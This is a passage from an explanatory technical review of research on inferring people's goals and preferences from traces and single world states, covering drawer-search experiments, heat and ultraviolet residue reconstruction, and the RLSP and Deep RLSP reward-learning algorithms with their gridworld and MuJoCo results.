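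*The Signature of All Things* (Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) tested whether children can make this kind of inference. Thirty-five children aged four to six saw pairs of pictures of dressers with different drawers open, and were asked which dresser a particular person had left behind. In four cases the person was searching for an object, and either knew exactly where it was, knew roughly where it was, had no idea, or remembered only after starting to search. In a fifth case the person was just playing. The paper reports that the children's answers varied across these cases much as a Bayesian model predicted. *Bootstrapping new knowledge from abstract representations* (Pelz, 2021) reports that adults can also infer a person's goals and state of mind from a trace alone.

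Open drawers can suggest whether a searcher knew where to look. Suppose a dresser has six drawers, and a person looking for a scarf opens them one at a time, leaves them open and stops on finding it. Someone who knows where the scarf is opens one drawer, while someone with no idea is equally likely to open any number from one to six. If the person was equally likely to know or not know beforehand, a single open drawer gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/6), or about 0.86, that they knew. Two open drawers would rule out that they knew, but a single open drawer doesn't rule out a lucky guess.

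The children had an easier task than an observer in a real bedroom, since they chose between two pictures and already knew which state of mind to match. Six open drawers could mean that someone was searching for one scarf without knowing where it was, or that they wanted six things and knew where each one was. To infer what the person wanted, an observer therefore also has to infer what they believed.

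### Searching backwards from a snapshot

The crumb model is implemented with *rejection sampling*, which is simple but wasteful. It simulates someone walking from a door to a goal and discards the path if it misses the crumbs. For a room of 49 squares, Lopez-Brau and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of door and goal and 1,000 trajectories for each, or over 300,000 trajectories per goal. In a large building, nearly every simulated path would miss the crumbs.

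*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to avoid most of this waste, borrowed from computer graphics. To work out how bright a point in a picture should be, a graphics program can trace rays backwards from the camera until they meet a lamp. This is much quicker than following rays from every lamp in case some reach the camera. The paper's method similarly starts from the observed state and works outwards. This state is usually a snapshot of a person partway through a journey, so the evidence is the person's position rather than something they left behind.

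The method simulates one path forwards from the snapshot to a possible goal and another backwards to a possible starting point, so every sample passes through the observed state. As in the crumb model, longer paths count for less, because the snapshot could have caught the person anywhere along the way. Three techniques from graphics make the backward search practical:

- The program prefers earlier states from which a sensible person would have moved to the current one. It then adjusts each sample's weight to correct for the preference.
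- After each backward step it stops with a fixed probability, say 0.1, because a path could go back for ever. It divides the weight of the paths that continue by 0.9, which keeps the average correct.
- If there are few possible starting points, it also simulates some paths forwards from them and stores these, so that a backward path can join up with a stored one.

Chandra and colleagues also tested the method on harder problems than the plain grid. In one, locked doors stood between a person and some of the gems they might want. A person standing next to a green key probably wants the gem that the key will help them reach. Participants inferred this, and the method gave the same answer. In another, a fire alarm had interrupted someone spelling a word with six lettered blocks. The observer had to infer from the blocks left on the table which word the person had in mind and which blocks they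 had touched. The blocks are a trace in the strict sense, but the goal they point to is unfinished, so a robot that treated the partial word as complete would preserve something nobody wanted. Across these problems, judgements from 200 participants correlated strongly with the method's answers.

The paper puts the saving at up to 30,000-fold, since it compares ten samples per goal with the 300,000 used earlier. That overstates the gain on the simple grid. The researchers measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. They took the new method's own answers after 1,000 samples as the standard:

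| Problem | Rejection sampling, 10 samples | New method, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with two doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Locked doors, person holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Lettered blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

On the grid with two doors, even rejection sampling came close after ten samples, so it needed far fewer than 300,000. The blocks are better evidence for the new method, because rejection sampling was almost useless there and sometimes failed to find a single usable path in 1,000 attempts. But the new method's error of 0.358 is still considerable, and ten samples were not enough to solve that problem.

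Unlike the reward-learning algorithm of Shah and colleagues, the method doesn't require information about how long the person had been acting. It requires the rules of the environment and a list of possible goals, and it calculates a probability for each goal in turn. That works for three gems but would be slow if the list covered everything a person might want from a kitchen.

Language models did poorly on a related task in 2024. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to judge from visual evidence, sounds or both which of two agents had done something in a home. GPT-4's overall accuracy was close to people's, but its answers correlated only very weakly with theirs from case to case. By contrast, a model that simulated the possible events reproduced the human pattern well. In *MARPLE*, a study of longer cases, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that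 people did better than both simulation and GPT-4. GPT-4 had trouble understanding how the environment had changed.

### Heat and ultraviolet residue

Cameras can also record traces that people can't see. A chair stays warm after someone gets up, and skin oil or sunscreen on a table can show up under ultraviolet light. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (Bacca, Conteras and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can use such traces to describe what has just happened.

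They staged 100 scenes, 25 each of sitting or standing up, touching something, moving objects, and spilling or cleaning up liquids. Each interaction lasted up to 30 seconds, and cameras recorded the fading traces for about three minutes afterwards. A model received an ordinary photograph, a heat image, an ultraviolet image and the number of seconds since the event. It had to fill in a sentence template naming the object and what someone had done with it. An image generator then used the completed sentence to edit the photograph into a picture of the earlier scene.

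GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the five models compared. Thirty seconds after the event, it named the right action in 88.4% of cases, the right object in 91.2% and the right material in 85.7%. It got all three right in 78.3% of cases. That figure would have been about 69% if its mistakes were independent, so they tended to fall in the same difficult scenes. LLaVA-NeXT, the weakest of the five, got all three right in 58.2%.

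It isn't clear how much of this accuracy came from the residues. Sitting is a good guess from an ordinary photograph of an empty chair, even without a heat image. The researchers compared combinations of cameras, but they scored the reconstructed pictures, not the descriptions. One score measured how well the main object's position matched its position in the real earlier frame, with 1 a perfect match. It was 0.41 with the ordinary photograph alone, 0.57 with the photograph and heat image, and 0.64 with the photograph and ultraviolet image. It was 0.57 with all three images, and 0.74 when the generator also had the written description. On several measures, adding the description helped more than adding a third camera.

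The traces also fade quickly. Bacca and colleagues describe the cooling of a touched surface with the formula

T(t) = T_room + (T₀ − T_room) · exp(−k · t),

where T(t) is the temperature t seconds after contact, T₀ is the temperature at the moment of contact and k is the rate of cooling. They set the room at 28 °C, the contact at 34 °C and k at 0.03 per second. The middle column below works out how much warmth this would leave, and the last gives the position score with all three images and the description.

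| Seconds since the event | Warmth left above room temperature | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 °C | 0.89 |
| 30 | 2.4 °C | 0.74 |
| 60 | 1.0 °C | 0.85 |
| 120 | 0.2 °C | 0.71 |
| 180 | 0.03 °C | 0.51 |

The score is higher at 60 seconds than at 30, but the traces can't have improved in that time, and differences of about 0.1 are probably best ignored in a test of this size. The drop at three minutes is larger and makes physical sense, since a warm handprint had almost disappeared after two. Ultraviolet traces lasted longer, so late reconstructions were better in scenes that had them.

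A robot entering a room wouldn't usually know how long ago somebody had left. The researchers therefore solved the cooling formula for time, using the remaining warmth. Their estimates averaged 27, 56 and 114 seconds for true delays of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, and using them made the pictures only slightly worse. However, the formula uses one starting temperature and one cooling rate for everything, even though metal loses heat much faster than a cushion. It would also fail outdoors on a windy day.

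All 100 scenes were simple and staged, and the models only had to identify what had happened, not why. Heat on a chair is evidence that someone sat there, but a heat image of the chair doesn't show what else was available, so we can't tell from it whether they like that chair or took the only free one. Bacca and colleagues also warn about surveillance, because people who know they are off camera may not expect a machine to reconstruct what they did a minute earlier.

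Their method also commits to one account of the past, even when several fit. An earlier heat-only study, *See the past* (2025), went further by requiring exactly one person in the reconstructed scene in some of its instructions to the image editor. This fixes in advance the number of people, which participants had to infer when they saw two piles of crumbs. *VeriScene* (2026) more cautiously reconstructs alleged crimes from photographs of the aftermath and two or three witness statements, at least one of them partly unreliable. Its system has to link every event it asserts to a particular photograph or statement. If the reconstruction depends on a contradiction that the evidence can't resolve, the system reports the conflicting items without choosing between them.

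## Inferring a reward function from a single state

An observer doesn't need to know exactly what Alice did to infer what she cares about. Two walks across the room may differ at every step and still both be evidence that she avoids the vase. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), Shah and colleagues' algorithm, relies on this. It considers every past that could have led to the observed state and searches for the reward function that makes that state most likely.

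### The problem

The robot arrives at time 0 and finds the room in state s₀. Alice has been acting since time −T, so T is the number of steps she has taken. The robot knows which states and actions exist, and it knows P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It doesn't know Alice's reward function, but assumes that it is a weighted sum of features, as before:

r(s) = θ · f(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …,

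where f(s) lists the features and θ their weights. The task is to find θ from s₀ alone.

Alice is again Boltzmann-rational, but here she chooses one step at a time instead of a whole path. At time t, she takes action a in state s with probability

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q_t(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all her possible actions a′. Q_t(s, a) is the value of the action to her, made up of the reward of the present state and the value of the states that may follow:

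Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′), with V_t(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_t(s, a)).

There is no separate β, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. A large weight can therefore mean that Alice cares a lot or that she makes few mistakes.

If each action has only one possible outcome, multiplying the probabilities of these step-by-step choices gives the formula for whole paths used earlier. If outcomes depend on chance, the two differ, because Alice has to choose before she knows what will happen. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model defined over whole paths would have a built-in bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

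*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives this kind of choice rule from axioms. One axiom is that adding an irrelevant option must not change how often the agent picks one existing option relative to another. The derivation is a reason to design an artificial agent that follows the rule, but it isn't evidence that Alice follows it.

The probability of a trajectory τ is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of each action and each outcome along the way:

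p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) · Π π_t(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The probability of the observed state, p(s₀ | θ), is the sum of p(τ | θ) over every trajectory that ends in that state, as in the vase example.

Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a brute-force solution that simulates Alice under every possible reward function and keeps the ones that lead to rooms like this one. There are infinitely many sets of reward weights, so RLSP instead starts with one set and repeatedly adjusts it to make s₀ more likely. A Gaussian prior centred on zero keeps each weight close to zero unless the evidence favours another value.

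The output is a single best estimate of θ, with no measure of how certain it is. A weight near zero could mean that the robot has either good evidence that Alice is indifferent or no evidence. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples many plausible sets of weights, which preserves this distinction. It was slower and noisier in their first trials, and they didn't test it further.

Jeon and colleagues suggest a different formula for the same evidence. They treat the state as an option that Alice chose, and value it by the average reward of all the routes that end there, counting each route equally. If one sensible route and a thousand aimless ones lead to the same state, the aimless ones dominate the average. RLSP instead weights each route in its sum by how likely Alice would be to take it.

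### What changes the weights

The direction of adjustment is the gradient of the log-likelihood:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ).

The term on the far right is the change in θ that would make a given past more likely. RLSP averages these changes over all possible pasts, weighting each past by its probability given the observed state and the current estimate of θ. Adjusting the estimate changes these probabilities, so RLSP recalculates them and the average after each adjustment.

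For a single past, the gradient is a sum over Alice's steps from time −T to time −1:

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ [ f(s_t) + E[F_{t+1}(s′)] − F_t(s_t) ].

F_t(s) is the total of each feature Alice would collect on average between time t and time 0 if she started from s and the current θ were right. The last term is the total she could expect before choosing her action, and the other two are the features of her present state and the total she could expect after acting. The bracket measures how much her choice raised or lowered the expected total of each feature. If Alice carries an apple towards a basket when she could have wandered off, she raises the expected number of apples in baskets, and the weight on that feature goes up.

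E[F_{t+1}(s′)] averages over every state her action might have led to, including those that didn't occur. Suppose she tosses an apple at the basket from across the garden and it goes in, though such a shot succeeds only one time in ten. In the formula, her throw counts as a one-in-ten chance of getting an apple into the basket, because that is what she chose. The standard formula for inverse reinforcement learning compares the features that occurred with those expected, and relies on many demonstrations to average out luck. Shah and colleagues had only one final state, so they derived the exact version.

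If each action has only one possible outcome, the gradient is the features of Alice's past behaviour minus the features she would be expected to collect. Lindner and Shah explain that each adjustment favours the behaviour that must have produced the observed state over the behaviour that the current estimate predicts.

The room with four equally short paths shows this in numbers. Treat each crossing as a separate choice, and let θ be the weight on walking over the vase. The vase survives n crossings with probability (3 / (3 + e^θ))ⁿ, and the gradient is

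0 − n · e^θ / (3 + e^θ).

The zero is the number of times Alice walked over the vase in any past that left it intact. The other term is the number of times she would be expected to do so under the current estimate. After ten crossings, starting from θ = 0, the gradient is −2.5, so the weight falls. Without a prior it would go on falling for ever, because a stronger dislike always fits an intact vase slightly better. With a prior whose standard deviation is 1, it settles at these values:

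| Crossings | Weight on walking over the vase | Chance per crossing at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | −1.05 | 0.10 |
| 100 | −2.55 | 0.03 |

If the vase stood where an indifferent Alice would walk over it only once in a thousand crossings, the weight after ten crossings would be about −0.01.

### Adding up every past at once

If Alice has five actions at each step, such as moving in four directions or staying put, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 actions. RLSP uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them. Its model of Alice depends only on the present state and the time, so all the pasts that reach the same state at the same time can share one calculation.

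Each adjustment of θ takes two passes. One runs backwards from time 0 to time −T and computes the value of each action, the probability that Alice takes it, and the expected features F, starting from F₀(s) = f(s).

The other pass runs forwards and keeps two records for every state. One is p_t(s), the probability that Alice is in s at time t. The other, G_t(s), adds up the brackets from every past that reaches s at time t, with each past multiplied by its probability. Writing g_t(s, a) for the bracket that belongs to one step, the updates are

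p_{t+1}(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π_t(a | s) · p_t(s),

G_{t+1}(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π_t(a | s) · [p_t(s) · g_t(s, a) + G_t(s)],

where both sums run over all states s and actions a. G starts at zero, and the starting probabilities are whatever the robot believes about where Alice began. At the end of the pass, the gradient is G₀(s₀) / p₀(s₀).

In a world with 1,000 states and five actions, 20 steps involve only 100,000 combinations of state, action and time. The main obstacle is the number of states, which doubles with every object that can be whole or broken. A room with 20 breakable objects has over a million states for each place Alice could stand.

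### From a reward function to behaviour

A robot that acted on the inferred reward alone would usually do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward when she arrived at s₀, so it is likely to give s₀ the highest reward of any state, and the easiest way to stay there is to stand still. This makes the algorithm awkward to evaluate, because a robot that stands still avoids breaking vases whether or not it has inferred anything.

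Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot an instruction as well, in the form of a specified reward that leaves out something Alice wants. The robot acts on the sum

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec,

where λ sets how much the instruction counts against the inferred reward. They then measured how much of the true reward the robot obtained, as a fraction of what the best possible behaviour would obtain. They tuned λ for RLSP and its rivals alike. A homeowner couldn't tune it by the same score, since that would require already having the true reward written down.

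They also tried centring the prior over what Alice wants on the specified reward, instead of adding that reward afterwards. This looks more principled, but it assumes that what Alice wanted in the past probably resembles what she is asking for now. People usually give a robot an instruction because they want something to change, so her past wants and her current request should differ in predictable ways. The two methods performed similarly, though adding the reward afterwards was perhaps slightly more robust.

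RLSP had three rivals:

- A robot that follows only the specified reward.
- A robot that also pays a penalty for any difference between the current features and those of s₀.
- A robot that uses relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been had it done nothing.

### Five small worlds

Each test took place in a gridworld, a small map of squares on which the robot moves one step at a time. At first, the robot knew the exact state of the world when Alice started.

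| Policy | Vase room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries (easy) | Batteries (hard) | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for changed features | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Partly | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Partly | Fails | Succeeds |
| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

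**Vase room.** The instruction rewards only reaching the purple door, and a robot that follows it literally walks over the vase. Both penalties prevent this, because breaking the vase changes a feature and makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. RLSP also avoids the vase, because it infers a negative weight on broken vases. It gives carpets a small positive weight, although walking on them leaves no trace, because the robot knew where Alice had started and finished and most routes between those points happened to cross carpet.

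**Toy train.** A train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for changed features breaks the train immediately, because a broken train's position stops changing. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain s₀, but infers a negative weight on broken trains. Relative reachability also protects the train, because breaking it is irreversible.

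**Apple collection.** There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The specified reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has to infer from the scene that it should harvest apples. The penalties can't produce this behaviour because they only discourage change. RLSP gives a positive weight to apples in the basket, a small positive weight to carrying an apple, and a negative weight to apples on trees. Alice may not dislike apples on trees or enjoy carrying them, but the robot still harvests apples as she would want.

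**Batteries.** The train can't break in this version, but it stops after ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started, and one is left. She wants the train running and the robot at the purple door. In the easy version, the specified reward includes both goals, and the penalties work only if they are weak enough to let the robot use the battery. In the hard version, the specified reward includes only the door. RLSP infers from the running train and the missing battery that Alice wants the train to run, so the robot waits at the door and leaves only to deliver the last battery.

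RLSP also infers that Alice doesn't want batteries lying around, because wanting to get rid of a battery and wanting to run the train would both explain what it observes. The mistake is harmless in this test, but in a house with a drawer full of spares, a robot with the same weights might put batteries into things just to use them up.

**Far-away vase.** The vase was far from Alice's path from the bottom left corner to the black door, but it is on the robot's path to the purple door. Any walk on which Alice broke the vase would have been so roundabout that it contributes almost nothing to the likelihood. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks over the vase. With either penalty, the robot avoids the vase, since the penalties don't depend on where Alice walked.

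### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

A robot arriving in a real home wouldn't know the earlier state of the room, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, under which every starting state was equally likely. RLSP now also succeeded with the far-away vase. Under this prior, Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest way to the black door would then have gone over the vase. The vase was intact, which is some evidence that she wasn't indifferent to breaking it, so the weight on broken vases became negative.

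But the evidence is weak. Suppose there are ten equally likely starting points, and an indifferent Alice would have had a 50% chance of breaking the vase from one of them and no chance from the others. The vase would then survive with probability 0.95 if she was indifferent and about 1 if she cared. An observer who began at even odds would raise their probability that she cared to only 0.51. Still, even a very small penalty for breaking the vase can make the robot go around it if the detour loses it almost no reward.

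Alice had in fact started in the corner, so the robot reached the right behaviour by considering walks she never took. The room would have looked the same even if she hadn't cared about the vase, and the robot would still have avoided it. Avoiding it unnecessarily would do little harm here, and uncertainty about the past makes the robot usefully cautious. But the robot hasn't learned anything about Alice that it couldn't infer before.

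In the other worlds, the uniform prior mostly made the inferred weights smaller:

- In the vase room, the penalty on broken vases shrank, because from many starting points Alice would never have had a chance to break one. The spurious liking for carpets disappeared.
- In the train room, the penalty on broken trains grew slightly, perhaps because Alice might have started closer to the track.
- The weight on apples in the basket fell. One or both of the apples could have been there from the start, in which case Alice had shown less interest in collecting them.
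- With the batteries, RLSP gave a positive weight close to zero to letting the train lose charge. Alice must have inserted the battery two steps before the robot arrived, so if the train had started with little charge, she had let it run down first.

The robot still behaved well in every case. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need not be particularly careful about this prior. Their conclusion is reasonable for these worlds, where a weight usually needs only the right sign to produce the right behaviour, but it is less convincing for a robot that must decide whether saving a vase is worth spilling a cup of coffee.

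### Assuming the wrong length of time

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting, T. Shah and colleagues varied the T that RLSP assumed but kept the true value fixed. They used the uniform prior over starting states because, when the starting state was known, RLSP often detected that Alice could not have reached s₀ from it in the assumed time.

If the assumed time is too short, the robot learns little about what Alice wants, even if it knows exactly which steps she took, because one or two steps could serve almost any goal.

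If the assumed time is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid, but it can become overconfident, because an unbroken vase is stronger evidence of care after 100 crossings than after ten (see the table of weights above). If Alice has crossed the room only once, a robot that assumes 100 crossings will give the vase a weight of −2.55 when the evidence supports only −0.21. These tests couldn't expose that mistake because Alice did want the vases and trains intact.

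Overestimating how long Alice has been acting does more harm when RLSP has to infer a task. Two apples in a basket suggest that she is keen on apples if she has had only a few minutes. If she has had 100 steps and an apple takes six, she could have collected 16, so two suggest that she doesn't care much about them. In the battery example, the state of the train implies that somebody inserted a battery two steps ago, so RLSP has to suppose that Alice waited until step 98 of 100 to do it. Hardly any reward function would explain that, so performance falls.

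When T was wrong, the robot's performance fell towards what it would have achieved with the specified reward alone, so RLSP did no harm in these tests. Shah and colleagues doubt that this will hold in the real world, where people have long plans made up of smaller ones. A robot that sees only the end of such a plan may infer the wrong preferences with some confidence.

### What the tests establish and what they assume

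The tests show that a single state can contain enough information for a robot to avoid harm that its instructions don't mention and to take up a task that nobody gave it. The apples and hard battery tests also show that the algorithm can identify some changes as welcome, which penalties for change do not do. Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show particular properties of the algorithm, so its success in five of the six tests doesn't indicate how often it would work elsewhere.

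RLSP depends on several things that the researchers supplied:

- **Known dynamics.** A running train is evidence that somebody supplied a battery only because the robot knows that trains stop after ten steps without one. If it thought they ran for ever, it would learn nothing from a running train.
- **Hand-chosen features.** The researchers counted broken vases as one feature, so evidence about one vase applied to all of them. They included a few irrelevant features, such as carpets, but the list was short. As Lindner and Shah note, an algorithm free to build any reward function from one state might simply reward that state and nothing else.
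- **One past agent.** RLSP attributes every trace to Alice unless the environment could have produced it. If a housemate filled the basket, RLSP would still conclude that Alice likes harvesting apples.
- **A fixed level of skill.** Alice chooses equally well from her first step to her last. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who begin badly and improve. They prove that some algorithms can still learn such a person's preferences, and that in other settings no guarantee is possible. Their observer watches the person act, whereas a robot looking at a finished room can't tell the early mistakes from the later choices.
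- **An end point.** In the model, Alice's plans finish exactly when the robot arrives. If it arrives while she is chopping onions for soup, RLSP treats the chopped onions as the result she was working towards.

Good features and knowledge of the dynamics are the hardest of these to supply outside a gridworld. A robot can't learn the dynamics from a single state, so it would need to learn them another way, such as from its own experience of acting.

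### When the room and the instruction disagree

Suppose Alice's room is messy because she has been too busy to clean it. The reward inferred from the room gives the robot no reason to clean and may even favour the mess. If she then asks the robot to tidy up, adding a reward for tidying to the inferred reward weighs her request against her past behaviour.

A larger λ can make the instruction win, but it also weakens everything else that the robot has inferred. Say that RLSP gives a value of 2 to leaving the books on her desk where they are and 0.8 to keeping a vase intact. Her instruction gives 1 for a tidy desk and another 0.5 for finishing quickly, which would mean knocking over the vase. The robot's options are then worth:

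| Option | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Tidy carefully | λ − 2 |
| Tidy quickly and break the vase | 1.5λ − 2.8 |

Tidying carefully is better than doing nothing only if λ is above 2, and better than breaking the vase only if λ is below 1.6. No value of λ makes the robot do what Alice wants, because the sum has to override one of her inferred preferences and preserve another.

Shah and colleagues propose splitting the inferred reward into θ_task, which covers whatever Alice was doing at the time, and θ_frame, which covers the background conditions she wants maintained whatever anyone is doing. Going to the black door belongs to the task, and not breaking vases belongs to the frame. The robot would then act on

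θ_frame + λ · θ_spec.

In the example, the books lie open because of Alice's own project, so their position belongs to θ_task and drops out of the sum. The robot now prefers careful tidying for any λ between 0 and 1.6. Shah and colleagues raise the opposite problem about the apples, where a robot may perform a task it inferred from the room instead of the one Alice has just set. The split would also deal with this problem.

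A single state doesn't show which preferences belong to the task and which to the frame. The proposal is to look for preferences that stay the same when tasks vary, either across several people with different goals in the same place or across one person's changing goals. If some people headed for the black door and others for the kitchen, and all of them walked round the vase, avoiding the vase probably wasn't part of any one task.

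In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) later tested this idea with demonstrations instead of traces. They gave a simulated robot arm a known reward for each task, such as closing a drawer, and had it learn an unknown "common-sense" reward that all the tasks shared. In one version, the shared reward was for moving part of the arm at a certain speed.

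When the arm learned from a single task, it copied the expert's speed well. But a new arm trained from scratch on the learned reward did not reach that speed, even on the same task, so the first arm had imitated the expert without learning a usable account of what the expert wanted. New arms trained on rewards learned from one type of task reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on that type, but only 20% to 50% on the others. Training on a variety of tasks produced a reward that transferred. The single-task test alone used 60,000 recorded trajectories, far more data than a robot has when it can only look at one room.

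A learner can also treat the background conditions as strict rules. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) looks for constraints that experts obey whatever their task, and recovers the true ones in some simulated control problems. The result depends on what the learner assumes about behaviour it hasn't seen. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that counts all such behaviour as unsafe and can perform very poorly on new tasks. Strict rules also can't represent mild preferences. Glazer and colleagues point out that people may want a robot to avoid wasting electricity without forbidding it to use any.

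*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) examines what a robot should do when evidence about a reward function conflicts, as when Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Bayes' rule would normally combine the two pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. But if the model used to interpret either one is wrong, every candidate reward function may be very unlikely according to at least one source, and the combined answer can be meaningless. Adding the rewards avoids this, but commits the robot to a single compromise. If one source assigns 3 to cake, 0 to toast and 2 to pasta, and the other assigns 0 to cake, 3 to toast and 2 to pasta, the sum favours pasta, which neither source ranks first.

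Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines behaviour instead of weights. It simulates a set of trajectories, a random proportion of them from an agent pursuing one reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the other. It then infers one reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeats the process with other proportions to get a range of candidates. Acting on any candidate yields at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two original reward functions.

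The researchers tested this in a small simulated kitchen. With one reward for cake and another for toast, the robot ought to make dough, which both need, and then wait. The new method was among the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward, although the robot occasionally did nothing at all. The researchers wrote both of those rewards by hand. In the test where RLSP supplied one of the rewards, it inferred from a cake already in the kitchen that Alice wanted cakes, and the other reward was consistent with that. The method has therefore not been tested on a real conflict between a reward inferred from a room and one given by an instruction.

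Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot could ask Alice about a conflict. It would first have to know which of its inferences are well supported, because asking about every small weight would annoy her. RLSP's single estimate doesn't contain that information, but the slower sampling version does. The robot could then ask only when her instruction contradicts a preference it is sure of.

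## Replacing hand-built models with learned ones

RLSP has to visit every state Alice's world could be in, which is impractical in a real kitchen and impossible for a simulated body whose joint angles vary continuously. Lindner and Shah addressed this with Deep Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (Deep RLSP), which samples likely pasts instead of adding up all of them, and learns its features from data. Other researchers, working on household robots, ignore the past and look for patterns in how people arrange their things.

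### Simulating the past backwards

A program can predict the future by alternating between a policy, which picks an action, and a model of the environment, which predicts the next state. Deep RLSP runs the same loop in reverse. Its *inverse policy* guesses which action the agent has just taken to reach a state, and its *inverse environment model* guesses which state the agent was in before taking it. Starting from the observed state s₀ and alternating between the two gives a complete past, whose probability is

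p(past | s₀, θ) = Π π⁻¹(a_t | s_{t+1}) · P⁻¹(s_t | a_t, s_{t+1}),

where π⁻¹ is the inverse policy, P⁻¹ is the inverse environment model, and the product runs over the steps from −1 back to −T. Each guess needs only the state that came next, because in a Markov decision process later states add no further information about earlier ones. The method of Chandra and colleagues also steps backwards, but it works out the steps from known rules, whereas Deep RLSP learns them from examples.

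The examples for the inverse environment model come from an agent acting at random in a simulator. Each step provides a state, an action and the state that followed, and a neural network learns to predict the earlier state from the action and the later state. The inverse policy can't be learned from random behaviour, because the action that probably came before a state depends on what the agent wants. For each estimate of the reward weights θ, Deep RLSP therefore trains an ordinary forward policy on that reward, then trains the inverse policy on the forward policy's behaviour.

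Each adjustment of θ takes three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from s₀ and add up the features along each past.
2. From the earliest state of each past, simulate forwards an agent that pursues the current θ, and add up its features.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and move θ in that direction.

Suppose the current estimate is that Alice enjoys breaking vases, and the simulation goes back three steps from a room with an intact vase. Nothing can repair a broken vase, so this one must have been intact at all four moments, and the backward total of broken vases is 0. In the forward simulation, Alice might smash the vase at the first step, which gives a total of 3. The difference is −3, so the weight on broken vases falls. θ stops changing once the backward and forward averages agree.

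The exact RLSP gradient also corrects for luck, such as a long throw that happens to land in the apple basket. Deep RLSP omits this correction because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero over many observations. A robot that observes only one room would therefore give Alice full credit for a lucky throw. The omission probably did little harm in the main experiments because the physics was nearly deterministic.

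Deep RLSP begins by looking back one step. It adds another step when the adjustments become small or after ten adjustments, up to a maximum of ten steps. Each backward prediction is the input to the next, so errors build up. If every step enlarged the error by 20%, the error would be about six times as large after ten steps and about 240 times as large after thirty. Lindner and Shah tried thirty steps and got worse results than with ten.

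The number of steps no longer has to match the time Alice spent in the room, which removes one of RLSP's weaknesses. The tradeoff is that Deep RLSP's inverse models don't use information about where she started. Lindner and Shah give the example of seeing Alice leave San Francisco airport. An observer should infer a different flight if she started in New York than if she started in Tokyo. In principle, the method could even produce a past in which she was in the observed state all along and did nothing. The researchers tried giving more weight to pasts that began somewhere plausible, but this made no consistent difference.

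### Why the reward can't be a free-form network

The reward in Deep RLSP is still a weighted sum of features, but the features come from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to encode each state as a short list of numbers (30 here) and to rebuild the state from them.

A single state contains too little information to determine which features matter. As the previous section mentioned, a network that learned the whole reward function from one state might reward only that exact state, giving a moved newspaper the same low reward as a house fire.

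Deep RLSP avoids this because it learns the features beforehand, from data unrelated to what anyone wants. This is also a weakness, because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the state, and a cracked vase might matter less for that than the pattern of a rug. In the gridworlds of the previous section, the purple door is just another square, and nothing would lead an autoencoder to single it out. Lindner and Shah therefore gave Deep RLSP the original hand-chosen features when they tested it there. It then behaved as RLSP had in every world they tried, including learning little about the far-away vase. Sampling pasts can evidently replace listing them all, at least in worlds this small, but the tests did not evaluate the learned features.

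### Results on simulated bodies

The main tests used three bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a pendulum to balance upright, a two-legged "cheetah" that should run forwards or backwards, and a one-legged hopper. For each task, Lindner and Shah trained an agent on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. They used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from those states, trained a new agent on the inferred reward, and scored that agent on the true one.

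They compared it with two simpler methods. Feature matching ignores the past and rewards a state for having features like those of the observed state. GAIL, or generative adversarial imitation learning, trains an agent to behave so much like the examples that a second network can't tell them apart. For each state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL also received the action taken there and the state that followed. These are the average scores from a single example:

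| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
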